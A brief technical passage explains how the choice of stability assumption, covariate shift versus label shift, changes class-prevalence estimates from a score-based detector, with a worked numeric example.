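The choice of assumption can matter more than the choice of method. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares two ways of estimating class frequencies that assume different things stay stable. Averaging the calibrated probabilities is correct if a given score still corresponds to the same class probability, as under covariate shift that the calibration accounts for. Fitting a mixture of the two classes' score distributions, as EM and matrix inversion do, is correct under label shift.

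When the two-score detector gives 23% of cases a "high" score, the first approach estimates that 33.8% of cases are positive and the second estimates 5%. Both estimates fit the unlabelled scores equally well. A random sample of 50 labelled cases would contain about 17 positives if the first estimate were right and two or three if the second were.
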